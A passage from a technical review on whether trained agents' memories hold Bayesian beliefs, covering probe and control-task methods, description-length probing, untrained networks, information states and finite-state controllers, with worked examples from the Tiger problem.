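The first step writes out the divergence and averages over histories. The second step holds because the mutual information $I(S;H)$ is the average of $\log \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S)}$ and $I(S;M)$ is the same with $M$ in place of $H$, so $P(S)$ cancels in the difference. The result, $I(S;H \mid M)$, is the information about the hidden state that the full history contains but the memory has lost. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) uses the same identity in a theory of how to compress data while keeping what predicts a label.

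Putting the two equations together gives the decoder's whole penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(S \mid M)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log P(S \mid H)] + I(S;H \mid M) + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(\cdot \mid M)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid M)\big)\big]$$

Even an ideal observer would incur the first term. The last term measures how far the decoder falls short of the best possible one, and only $I(S;H \mid M)$ concerns the memory.

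In the Tiger problem with two sounds, the decoder that read the full lead had a log-likelihood of −0.28, and the one that read only the latest sound had −0.42. The difference, 0.145 nats before rounding (about 0.21 bits), is $I(S;H \mid M)$ for the memory with only the latest sound. That memory treats "left, left" and "right, left" as the same case, although their posteriors are 0.97 and 0.50. Its decoder gives 0.85 for both, which is the correct average. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this error grouping loss and constructs classifiers that are accurate and calibrated but still have high grouping loss.

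When a researcher compares a real decoder with the ideal observer, the gap between them includes both the information the memory lost and the information the decoder failed to extract. A small gap therefore shows that the memory has kept nearly everything relevant, but a large one could mean that the memory lost something or that the decoder was poor.

### A record that decodes as a belief

A memory can keep everything relevant without any inference. Suppose a Tiger agent's memory is a single number $m$ that starts at 0, and after each sound the agent replaces it with

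$$m \leftarrow 0.5\,m + 0.5\,x$$

where $x$ is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". After three sounds, there are eight possibilities:

| Sounds, oldest first | $m$ | $m$ in binary | Posterior for "tiger on the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 0 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| left, right, right | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| right, left, right | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| left, left, right | 0.375 | 0.011 | 0.85 |
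| right, right, left | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.15 |
| left, right, left | 0.625 | 0.101 | 0.85 |
| right, left, left | 0.75 | 0.110 | 0.85 |
| left, left, left | 0.875 | 0.111 | 0.995 |

The binary digits of $m$ are the sounds, newest first. Each sequence has its own value of $m$, so the memory has lost no information and $I(S;H \mid M)$ is zero. A flexible decoder trained on enough recordings learns the posterior for each of the eight values and matches the ideal observer exactly, with a log-likelihood of −0.18.

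The agent has not inferred anything, because its update only shifts the old digits along and adds a new one. If its hearing were right 65% of the time instead of 85%, the update would be the same and $m$ would take the same eight values. A decoder trained on the new recordings would return 0.65 where the old one returned 0.85. The agent would need the reliability of its hearing to compute a probability, but that reliability affects only the decoder.

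A linear decoder cannot recover this posterior. As $m$ goes from 0.375 to 0.5 to 0.625, the posterior falls from 0.85 to 0.15 and rises back to 0.85, but a linear function of $m$ cannot change direction. A logistic decoder has the same limitation because it passes a linear function through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. The best logistic decoder has a log-likelihood of about −0.26. It always guesses the side of the latest sound, which is right 85% of the time, while the ideal observer is right 94% of the time. The memory is the same for both decoders, so the whole difference comes from the decoder.

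The example works only if every recording has the same number of sounds, because a single "left" also gives $m = 0.5$. It also needs precise storage, because each new sound halves the effect of all the earlier ones, and a little noise would erase the oldest. As a precaution, Hennig and colleagues added noise to each unit before they fitted their decoders, with a standard deviation 5% as large as the unit's own. In the Tiger example, this much noise would blur any sound more than about five steps old.

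### Limits on the decoder's capacity

The most common precaution is to use a weak decoder, such as a linear map or a very small network. If a weak decoder succeeds, it cannot have done a complicated calculation, so the memory must already have the information in a convenient form.

Hewitt and Liang tested several ways to limit a decoder on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence by vectors that depend on the surrounding words. The decoders had to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear decoder was right 97.2% of the time, and a network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, 97.3%. A network with only 10 hidden units still reached 97.2%, so the larger one had far more capacity than the task needed. Smaller training sets and penalties on large weights also helped to limit decoders, but dropout, the most popular method, which switches off random units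 during training, did not do so consistently.

A linear decoder can still supply a belief, however. Suppose the Tiger agent stores its three sounds in three separate units, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The log-odds that the tiger is on the left are then

$$-5.20 + 3.47\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$$

and a logistic decoder recovers the posterior exactly. This memory is as much a plain list as the binary number was, and the decoder still has to learn the factor of 3.47 from its labels. Capacity limits therefore rule out complicated calculations by the decoder, but in some tasks Bayes' rule is not complicated. A linear decoder can also fail when an agent does compute a posterior but stores it in a form that is not linear.

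### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure what a decoder can do by itself. In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a decoder can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the decoder's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The linear decoder was right 71.2% of the time on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. The network with 1,000 hidden units was right 92.8% of the time, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was slightly more accurate than the linear decoder on the real task, but its accuracy there was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

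Researchers can also design the random labels to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), decoders predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often, so a decoder could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all the states at each position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 decoders in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Many agent experiments allow the same shortcut. If an agent walks down a corridor at a steady pace, elapsed time usually predicts where it is. Giving each time step a random label would show whether the decoder was relying on elapsed time.

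For an agent's beliefs, the corresponding control assigns a random label to each history. The binary memory would fail this control. As $m$ rises from 0 to 0.875, the best guess switches sides three times, about as often as a random labelling of the eight values, which switches 3.5 times on average. A decoder flexible enough to learn the real labels could also learn most random ones, so its selectivity would be low.

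The control is less effective for the memory with three separate units, because a logistic decoder can reproduce only 104 of the 256 ways to label the eight histories "left" or "right". The decoder would show fairly high selectivity even though it was computing the posterior from a plain list of observations. A control task detects a decoder that memorises, but it can miss one that has learned a simple rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI systems, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That inference is too strong when the property is a posterior that a simple rule could compute from raw observations.

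Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of decoder was right 74.48% of the time on a control task with random labels. This made it look like the least selective of those tested, but the researchers' other tests had suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the decoder. Each random label depends on the word it is assigned to, and a good representation may make that word easy to identify.

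### The case against limiting the decoder

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not restrict the decoder at all. In their view, the purpose of decoding is to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property. Any decoder's penalty gives a lower bound on this quantity:

$$I(S;M) \geq \mathbb{E}[-\log P(S)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(S \mid M)]$$

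The bound is tight only if the decoder matches $P(S \mid M)$. A weaker decoder can only loosen the bound, so researchers should use the best decoder they can train. Pimentel and colleagues reject Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the decoder has learned the task. If a decoder can learn the task from the representation, the representation must contain the information.

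Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag paired with each word in training. Preferring selective decoders therefore means preferring decoders that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their larger decoder often mislabelled names ending in "s" as plurals, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", and they suggested that less selective decoders may misrepresent the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a decoder's mistakes should be fixed by using a better decoder.

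Their argument implies, as they accept, that if a language model gives different vectors to different sentences, a perfect decoder would reveal facts about the language but nothing about the model. One could in principle recover each sentence from its vectors, so the vectors would contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Likewise, if an agent's memory never merges two histories, a perfect decoder for it is the ideal observer, whether the memory belongs to a trained agent, a random network or the binary counter.

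Pimentel and colleagues are right that the lost information, $I(S;H \mid M)$, should be estimated with the strongest decoder available, because a weak decoder makes the loss look larger than it is. But an estimate of zero cannot show whether the agent did any inference. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they leave it to others to define ease.

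### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such measure. They imagine that Alice has representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good decoder shortens her message, because the labels it predicts confidently take few bits to send. But Bob needs the decoder too, so the measure counts the bits for both the labels and the decoder.

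One version, the online code, avoids sending the decoder directly. Alice sends a small first block of $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical decoders on this block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until she has sent all the labels. If $y_1, \dots, y_B$ are the blocks of labels and $p_i$ is the decoder trained on the first $i$ of them, the total length is

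$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{B-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{i+1})$$

If a decoder needs many examples before it predicts well, the labels in the early blocks take many bits to encode. Two decoders with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different code lengths.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, the decoder was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, against 173 for the real ones. A second method, which counts the bits needed for the decoder's weights directly, gave 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. When they repeated the comparison at this layer with ten decoder designs, accuracy wrongly favored the random tags for eight of them, while description length favored the real tags for all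 ten.

A measure like this distinguishes a belief from a tangled record. After ten sounds, the binary memory of the Tiger agent has 1,024 possible values, and a decoder that does not already treat $m$ as a string of binary digits has to learn the posterior for many of them separately. A memory containing the lead would have 11 values, and a logistic decoder would need to learn one number, the 1.735 that converts the lead into log-odds. But a memory with ten separate units for the ten sounds would also give a short code, because the decoder needs little more than one weight per unit. Description length measures how convenient the memory is for a particular type of decoder, so it may not distinguish a belief from a tidy record.

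### Decoders given the raw history

A natural control is to train the same decoder on the agent's raw observations and actions, which tests whether the memory is just a tidy record of them. If the decoder predicts the hidden state as well from this raw history as from the memory, there is no reason to credit the agent with any inference.

Pimentel and colleagues used a similar comparison for language. They removed the context from each word's representation and measured how much information about the property was lost. This loss is the conditional mutual information $I(S;M \mid c(M))$, where $c(M)$ is the reduced representation. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that changing the representation in this way is equivalent to changing the labels, as control tasks do, provided the change is random.

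Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT, another language model that represents words in context, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than word vectors without context in only five languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, but by no more than about 12%. In some languages the measured gain was negative, although the true gain cannot be, because removing context cannot add information. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data. Even a large decoder's score therefore depends partly on how easy the information is to extract.

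Comparing an agent's memory with its latest observation alone shows whether the memory adds anything from the past. The memory cannot add information to the full history, because the agent computed it from that history. Any advantage over the full history must therefore come from the memory's form, so that comparison needs decoders of equal and limited capacity. In the Tiger example, a logistic decoder has a log-likelihood of −0.18 when it receives the three sounds as separate inputs and −0.26 when it receives the binary memory, so for this decoder the posterior is harder to read from the memory than from the raw observations.

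The comparison is more demanding when the hidden state changes. In Kaelbling and colleagues' row of four cells, the filter must spread the probabilities out after each move and rescale them after each observation. A linear decoder given a list of moves cannot reproduce these steps in general. If the decoder succeeds with the agent's memory but fails with the list, something between the observations and the decoder has transformed the history usefully. The transformation need not be learned inference, because a recurrent network with random weights also transforms its inputs.

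### Untrained networks

If a decoder does as well on an untrained network as on the agent, the result comes from the architecture and the decoder. Untrained networks often do well on this test. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word vectors, and a linear decoder labeled 96.3% of the parts of speech correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The two differed more in selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned labels. It was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo.

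Hennig and colleagues examined the problem in most detail for beliefs, using their simulated conditioning tasks. The networks learned to estimate value, the discounted reward still to come, which an ideal observer can calculate as a weighted sum of the 25 probabilities in its belief:

$$V_t = \sum_{k=1}^{25} V(k)\, b_t(k)$$

Here $V(k)$ is the value of being in state $k$. A network that computed the belief could therefore compute the value from it with a linear map. But the network only has to output one number, so it might learn a simpler solution.

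The researchers trained 12 networks at each of six sizes, from 2 units to 100, to see how much memory the task needs. Networks with only 2 units estimated value accurately. Their reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward that drive learning, matched those of a model that used exact beliefs. But a linear decoder recovered much less of the belief from these small networks than from larger ones, and predicted the true state less accurately. An agent can therefore predict reward accurately in this task even if a linear decoder can't recover the belief from its memory.

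The linear map recovered clearly more of the belief from the 50-unit networks after training than before, which suggests that training made the memory more like a belief. But the score before training depends on how the researcher chooses the random weights. These networks started from a standard setting, in which each odour or reward caused only a brief response.

Hennig and colleagues then made random networks whose responses lasted longer, by multiplying the random recurrent weights by a factor called the gain. They froze these weights and trained only the final linear map from the network's activity to the value estimate. For a range of gains, the frozen networks estimated value nearly as well as the fully trained ones. Linear decoders could also recover the beliefs and the true states from the frozen networks' activity, although training had not changed their memory.

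Engineers use this effect deliberately in reservoir computing. A large random network, called the reservoir, responds to each input with prolonged activity that rises and falls differently in every unit. The units therefore form a distinctive pattern at each moment after the input, and a linear readout can combine their activity to approximate almost any function of the recent past. Larger reservoirs give the readout more varied responses to combine, which explains why decoding from Hennig and colleagues' ordinary untrained networks also improved as the networks grew.

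These conditioning tasks suit a reservoir because the belief depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a reward and on how long ago it happened. In the task where 10% of trials have no reward, the probability that a reward is still coming is 0.90 just after the odour. If nothing happens, it falls to about 0.79 after 2 seconds and 0.54 after 2.4 seconds, and reaches zero after 2.8 seconds. A decoder can learn these values as a function of elapsed time, so the network only needs to track that time.

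### How long the memory lasts

Decoding scores miss how a belief changes from one moment to the next, which it does in a definite way, because they treat each moment separately. Hennig and colleagues therefore also compared how the networks' activity changed over time. They let each network settle into its resting state without input, gave it a single odour, and counted the 200-millisecond steps until its activity returned to rest. They called this number the network's odour memory and measured its reward memory in the same way.

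In the task with missing rewards, the ideal observer's belief returns to its resting state, "waiting for the next odour", 15 steps after an odour, because no reward can arrive more than 14 steps after it. After a reward, the belief returns to that state in about 10 steps, the shortest possible wait before another odour. An odour should therefore affect the memory for longer than a reward does.

Every trained network had a longer odour memory than reward memory. The random networks with the best-performing gain took around 200 steps to settle after either an odour or a reward. These random networks kept far more of the past than the task required, and the decoder extracted the relevant part. The measure also separated trained from untrained networks at every size, including those with 2 units.

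Training also adjusted the memory to each task. In the task where a reward always comes, an ideal observer never has to give up waiting, and training doesn't determine what a network should do if no reward arrives. All the networks trained on this task had longer odour memories than any network trained on the task with missing rewards.

In a third task, rewards were either small or ten times larger, and the size could change only between blocks of five trials. The animal or network had to remember which kind of block it was in. An ideal observer would remember this however long the wait between events. The trained network that the researchers examined in detail settled into a different pattern of activity for each kind of block, but after a long enough wait both patterns decayed to the same resting state. They stayed distinct for 65 steps, the longest wait in the training data. The network's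 memory therefore behaved like the belief over delays that occurred in training, but not over longer ones.

The duration measure is better evidence of learning than the decoding scores, since random weights alone did not reproduce the pattern. But it compares only two numbers with those of the ideal observer, so two countdown timers, one set to 15 steps after an odour and one to 10 steps after a reward, would pass the test without representing a probability. Two-way simulation is stricter because it checks each update against the Bayes filter. Only interventions on the memory can show whether the agent uses the information the decoder finds there.

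## The view that agents keep only what control requires

On a third view, we should expect an agent's memory to hold only what the agent needs to choose its actions, not the belief. Training on reward favours a distinction between two histories only if keeping it brings more reward. If the same future actions are best after both histories, the agent loses no reward by treating them alike, however much the two beliefs differ. This fits Hennig and colleagues' finding that networks of two units predicted reward accurately even though a linear decoder recovered little of the belief from them.

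### Information states

To test this view, researchers need an exact account of what control requires. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, provide one. Let $z_t = \sigma_t(h_t)$ be a summary of the history $h_t$. The summary is an information state if two conditions hold after every history and for every action:

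$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t, a_t]$$

$$\Pr(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The first condition is reward prediction, which means the summary gives the expected reward as accurately as the full history does. The second is self-prediction, which means the summary gives the probabilities of its own next value as accurately as the full history does. Self-prediction is worthless by itself, because a memory that always contains the same constant satisfies it perfectly (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging State and History Representations*).

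The same backwards argument that applies to the belief shows that the two conditions together are enough for optimal control. Self-prediction supplies the probabilities of the next summary. The argument does not involve hidden states, because Subramanian and colleagues model the environment as a box that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards.

The belief is an information state, and so is the full history, but some tasks also have much smaller ones. With linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the mean of the belief is an information state, so an agent can act optimally on a point estimate. Another example is a machine that wears out unseen and that an operator can pay to inspect. The machine's condition after its last inspection or repair and the time since then together form an information state. The operator can keep this record without knowing how fast the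 machine wears out, and someone who does know can compute the belief from it. An information state can therefore be the kind of record from which sceptics suspect decoders compute a belief.

### A tiger with a colour

The Tiger problem shows what the definition allows an agent to forget. Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be orange or white, and its growl has a pitch that matches its colour 70% of the time. The colour has no effect on reward. The hidden state now has four possible values, and an ideal observer keeps a probability for each. After two growls from the left, both at the pitch of a white tiger, the probability of "left" is 0.97 and the probability of "white" is 0.84. The tiger's position and colour are independent, so the probability of "left and white" is about 0.82.

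An agent that remembers only how many more "left" sounds than "right" sounds it has heard has an information state, because that difference determines the expected reward of every action and the probabilities of the next difference. A decoder trained to find the colour in this agent's memory would do no better than chance, even though the agent acts perfectly. In experiments by Lambrechts and colleagues, irrelevant variables like this colour partly faded from memory during training.

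One could go further and drop every distinction that doesn't change the current action. Suppose the memory contains a single bit, "open now" or "not yet". Together with the latest sound, this bit is enough for an agent following the optimal rule to choose its current action. The agent opens a door once it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. The last sound before it opens always comes from the side where the tiger is more likely to be, so that sound shows which door to avoid.

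The bit is inadequate at the next step because "not yet" covers leads of −1, 0 and +1. If the agent now hears "left", it should open the right-hand door if its lead was +1 and keep listening if it was 0 or −1, but the bit does not distinguish these cases. The bit fails the self-prediction condition for the same reason. After one more sound, the probability that it should change to "open now" is 0.745 if the lead was +1 or −1, and zero if it was 0. Keeping the bit correct would require going back to the full history. An agent therefore has to keep any distinction that will affect a later action, even if it does not affect the current one.

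The five-valued counter, which stops at +2 and −2, avoids this problem, but it is not an exact information state. An exact information state must be enough to predict reward after every history, including one in which an experimenter makes the agent listen to a third "left". The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 6.7 with a lead of two and 9.4 with a lead of three, but the counter has the same value in both cases.

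| Memory in the coloured Tiger problem | Enough for the best action now | Enough to follow the optimal rule | Predicts reward and itself after every history | Predicts the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open now" or "not yet" | yes, with the latest sound | no | no | no |
| Lead, stopping at ±2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Full lead | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Belief about side and colour | yes | yes | yes | yes |

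The full lead determines the probability that the tiger is on the left, so an exact information state for this problem leaves out the colour but keeps the whole belief about which side the tiger is on. The view that agents keep only what control requires goes further than the definition its supporters use, because the five-valued counter would meet an agent's needs but not the definition.

### Approximate information states

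Subramanian and colleagues give an approximate version of the definition, which allows errors. A summary comes with a model that predicts the reward and the next summary. After every history and for every action, the predicted reward must be within $\varepsilon_t$ of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution over next summaries must be within a distance $\delta_t$ of the true one. This distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class.

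Suppose an agent plans as if its model were exact and calculates a value $\hat V_t$ for each summary. These values differ from the true optimal values by at most $\alpha_t$, where

$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon_t + \rho(\hat V_{t+1})\,\delta_t + \alpha_{t+1}$$

and $\alpha$ is zero after the last step. The factor $\rho(\hat V_{t+1})$ converts an error in the predicted distribution into an error in value. If the distance is total variation, which here means the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\rho$ is half the gap between the largest and smallest values. The agent might overestimate the action it chooses by $\alpha_t$ and underestimate the best action by the same amount, so it loses at most $2\alpha_t$ compared with the best use of the full history.

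The counter that stops at two shows how conservative this guarantee is. With one decision left, only the reward error matters. When the counter reads +2, the true lead could be two or more, and opening the right-hand door could be worth anything from 6.7 to nearly 10. The best single prediction is about 8.3, so $\varepsilon$ is about 1.7 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 3.3. The actual loss is zero, because opening the right-hand door is the best action throughout this range.

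Over long tasks the guarantee can become too weak to be useful. For a compressed state in a discounted task without a fixed end, Subramanian and colleagues bound the loss by

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\mathrm{span}(r)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\mathrm{span}(r)$ is the gap between the largest and smallest rewards. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, so that no agent can collect more than 100. Even with perfect reward prediction, a $\delta$ of only 0.01 allows a loss of 99. The theorem explains which errors matter, but agents with much larger errors may still perform well.

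Subramanian and colleagues use the same theory to show that if a decoder can recover the belief from an agent's memory with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$ across all the probabilities, after every possible history, then the memory supports a nearly optimal policy. The policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Researchers usually report a decoder's average error on the histories an agent happened to meet, and a low average is a weaker condition. The result also shows only that a good policy could use the memory, and the agent itself might still act badly. A memory can also support a good policy when the belief can't be decoded from it. In the coloured Tiger problem, the full lead is enough to act perfectly but contains no information about colour.

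An approximate summary can also be a list of recent events. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, treat the last $l$ actions and observations as the agent's state. They prove that the error in the optimal value falls exponentially as $l$ grows, provided that each step of the Bayes filter brings any two beliefs closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Under this condition, the distant past soon stops mattering. The Tiger problem does not meet the condition while the agent listens, because the tiger stays where it is. Two observers who started out certain of opposite sides would never agree, whatever they heard.

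### From optimal values to observations

Ni and colleagues rank summaries of the history by how much each must preserve. The least demanding kind preserves only optimal values, so two histories can share a summary only if each action has the same optimal value $Q^*$ after both. A self-predictive summary satisfies the two conditions for an information state. An observation-predictive summary is enough to predict the reward and the next observation, and the agent can update it from its previous value, the last action and the new observation.

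Every observation-predictive summary is also self-predictive, and every self-predictive summary preserves optimal values, but neither statement holds in reverse. The full lead in the coloured Tiger problem is self-predictive but does not predict the pitch of the next growl. A summary can also preserve optimal values without being self-predictive. For example, a task without discounting might contain two situations. In one, the agent receives a reward of 1 now, then sees a green light and receives nothing more. In the other, it receives nothing now, then sees a red light and receives 1 afterwards. The total reward is 1 in both, so a summary of optimal values can merge the two situations, but the merged summary predicts neither the immediate reward nor what the memory will contain after the light.

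The belief is one of the observation-predictive summaries, and Ni and colleagues also call the whole group "belief abstraction." But a summary can predict observations perfectly without being a belief, because it need not distinguish hidden states that have identical futures. The counter that stops at two does not even preserve optimal values after every history, because $Q^*$ includes the values of actions the agent should not take.

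This ordering also gives a way to classify training methods. An ordinary recurrent agent that learned its values perfectly would have a summary that preserves optimal values, but its training objective guarantees nothing more. Ni and colleagues prove that adding self-prediction to a perfect value function produces reward prediction as well, because one can recover the expected reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next step:

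$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a] = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a') \mid z, a\big]$$

An agent can therefore aim for an information state by learning values and predicting its own next summary, without a separate model of reward.

Ni and colleagues compared the three kinds of summary by training agents that differed only in whether they had an extra prediction task and what it was. One set of experiments used simulated walking bodies. These tasks were fully observable, so they tested how agents compress an observation, not memory. The researchers added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As the noise grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own summaries, as one would expect if keeping irrelevant details hurts performance. But agents that learned only values did worse than both, which surprised the researchers,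 since these agents had no need to predict the noise. This suggests that an agent trained on reward alone may have trouble finding the small summary that would be enough for it.

Another set of experiments used 20 partially observable grid worlds in which the agent received a reward only when it succeeded. The agents that predicted observations learned fastest on average, followed by those that predicted their own summaries, then those that learned only values. The observations had no added noise, so predicting them wasted little effort. As the value-only agents trained, their memory came to vary along fewer independent directions. At least some of this reduction was probably harmful, because these agents also performed worst, though some of it may have been efficient forgetting.

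### Small controllers extracted from recurrent agents

Another way to study what control requires is to replace a trained network with a much smaller finite-state controller, which has a fixed list of memory nodes, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for moving to the next node. Kaelbling and colleagues drew one as a graph for the Tiger problem. If a controller with a few nodes performs as well as a recurrent network, the network's performance does not depend on a detailed belief.

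Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed an early method for reducing a recurrent agent's memory to a finite set of states. They trained a small network to compress the memory into units that could take only the values −1, 0 and +1, and to reconstruct the memory from those units. They did the same for the agent's processed observations, inserted both networks into the agent, and retrained it where necessary to match its original choices. Each pattern of the compressed memory units then served as a memory node. Finally, they used a standard algorithm to merge nodes that behaved identically.

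On six Atari games, some of the resulting controllers were tiny. A controller for Pong kept the perfect score of 21 with three nodes, one for each action. Its next node depended only on the current observation, so it used no memory. The Freeway agent always moved up, and the Bowling agent repeated a fixed sequence of actions and ignored the screen. The controllers for Breakout and Space Invaders used memory and had 6 to 12 nodes, but they scored well below the original networks. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best. The player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, and the compressed agent failed to do so because this situation came up too rarely during compression for the response to be preserved.

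Before the final merging step, the compressed memory for Pong had between 373 and 383 distinct patterns, which the algorithm reduced to three or four nodes. Koul and colleagues also trained networks to recognise strings of digits that followed simple rules. One rule required even numbers of both 0s and 1s, which takes only four nodes to check. In one run, the network trained on this rule answered perfectly with 316 patterns in its compressed memory. The networks' memories contained many more distinctions than their behaviour required, so although a small controller shows that an agent could have kept little information, it is not evidence that the agent did.

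Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted controllers for much larger problems. They trained recurrent agents on seven tasks with between 4,800 and 520,000 states, recorded the agents' observations and actions, and fitted controllers to make the same choices. One of their methods lets the user set the number of nodes, and controllers with three nodes came close to the original networks' performance on most tasks. In a network-scheduling problem with 117,000 states, for example, the recurrent agent scored −12.56 and the three-node controller −12.71. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, the agent reached its goal with probability 0.61 and the controller with probability 0.58.

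An exact belief over 520,000 states would need 519,999 independent numbers, so these results seem to support the view that agents can manage with much less. But the controllers also receive the current observation, which may reveal most of the state. In the pursuit task "evade", 314,000 states share 158,000 observations, so each observation leaves about two possible states on average. Showing that a small controller performs as well as the network also doesn't prove that the task needs so little memory, because the network may be far from optimal. In a rock-sampling task, the recurrent agent scored −48.17 and its three-node controller −48.70, but a planner with access to the model scored −36.91. Hudák and colleagues treat the network as a black box, so unlike Koul and colleagues, they don't examine what its memory contains.

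### When the reward changes

Critics object that an agent that keeps only what control requires has learned one task and little about its environment. If the reward changes, the agent may need information it didn't keep. Suppose an experimenter starts rewarding the Tiger agent for naming the tiger's colour. After two growls at the pitch of a white tiger, an agent with the full belief can answer "white" and be right 84% of the time. An agent with only the lead has to guess, and changing how it chooses actions wouldn't help, because its memory doesn't include the growls' pitch.

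Changing the size of a reward can have the same effect. If the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000, opening the right-hand door is worth about −20 with a lead of two and about +4 with a lead of three. An agent that tracks the full lead only has to wait longer before it opens a door, but one whose counter stops at two cannot tell when it has waited long enough. The exact information state is therefore still enough for choosing well after any change of reward that depends only on the tiger's side, while the five-valued counter may not be enough after a change in the penalty alone.

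Defenders of the view can reply that a new reward creates a new problem, which requires different information. The agent's failure shows that it had no full belief, but it had no reason to acquire one. If the reward had varied during training, remembering the colour would sometimes have helped, and a good memory would have included it. Lambrechts ends his thesis presentation by asking whether an agent could learn behaviour that generalises to all tasks. He equates such generalisation with optimal control under partial observability, which makes the task itself one of the things the agent cannot observe.

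This reply implies that whether to expect a full belief depends on how many different rewards the agent has had to prepare for. Suppose the reward is 1 in some hidden state $k$ and 0 in every other. The expected reward is then $b(k)$, the probability of that state. A memory that predicted the expected reward for every choice of $k$ would have to determine every probability in the belief.

Hudák and colleagues provide some evidence that the requirements grow in this way. They also trained single agents on families of problems that shared states, observations and actions but could differ in their rewards and in how actions changed the state. Small controllers were harder to extract from these agents. In an obstacle-avoidance family of 7,056 problems, the gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved. When the extracted model could keep a continuous memory instead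 of a few nodes, it matched the network again, so the limit on memory had caused the gap. Because the dynamics may vary as well as the rewards, the experiment does not show how much of the extra memory was needed because of the rewards alone.

An agent trained on a single reward may also keep more information than it needs, as the hundreds of memory patterns in the Pong agent suggest. A researcher could check this by freezing the memory, changing the reward and retraining only the part of the network that chooses actions. If the agent recovered, its memory must have contained the information that the new task required. But the retrained part would act as a decoder, so the sceptics' objection to decoders would apply to it too.

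## The view that a belief is shown by how it is updated

Most decoding experiments compare an agent's memory with a belief one moment at a time. On the fourth view, the memory must also change as Bayes' rule requires to count as a belief.

### The consistency condition

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, express this idea as an equation. They consider a machine, meaning anything with an internal state that changes when an input arrives. An observer interprets the machine by choosing a model and a reading map. The model gives the probabilities with which a hidden state changes and produces inputs. The reading map $\psi$ assigns a belief about the hidden state to every internal state of the machine. If the machine updates its memory $m$ with a function $u$, the interpretation is consistent when

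$$\psi(u(m,o)) = B(\psi(m),\, o)$$

for every memory and every observation $o$. Here $B(b,o)$ is the belief that the Bayes filter computes from the belief $b$ and the observation $o$ under the observer's model. On the left-hand side, the machine updates its memory and the observer then reads the result. On the right-hand side, the observer reads the old memory and then applies Bayes' rule. Both routes must end at the same probabilities. For an agent, both updates would also depend on its last action.

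In the Tiger problem, a simple counter passes this test. It stores the lead of "left" sounds, which is how many more of them the agent has heard than "right" sounds. The reading map converts a lead of one into a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If the agent hears another "left", Bayes' rule raises 0.85 to 0.97, and the counter moves to a lead of two, which the map also converts into 0.97. One example in Virgo and colleagues is a counter of the same kind, whose inputs match the hidden state 75% of the time.

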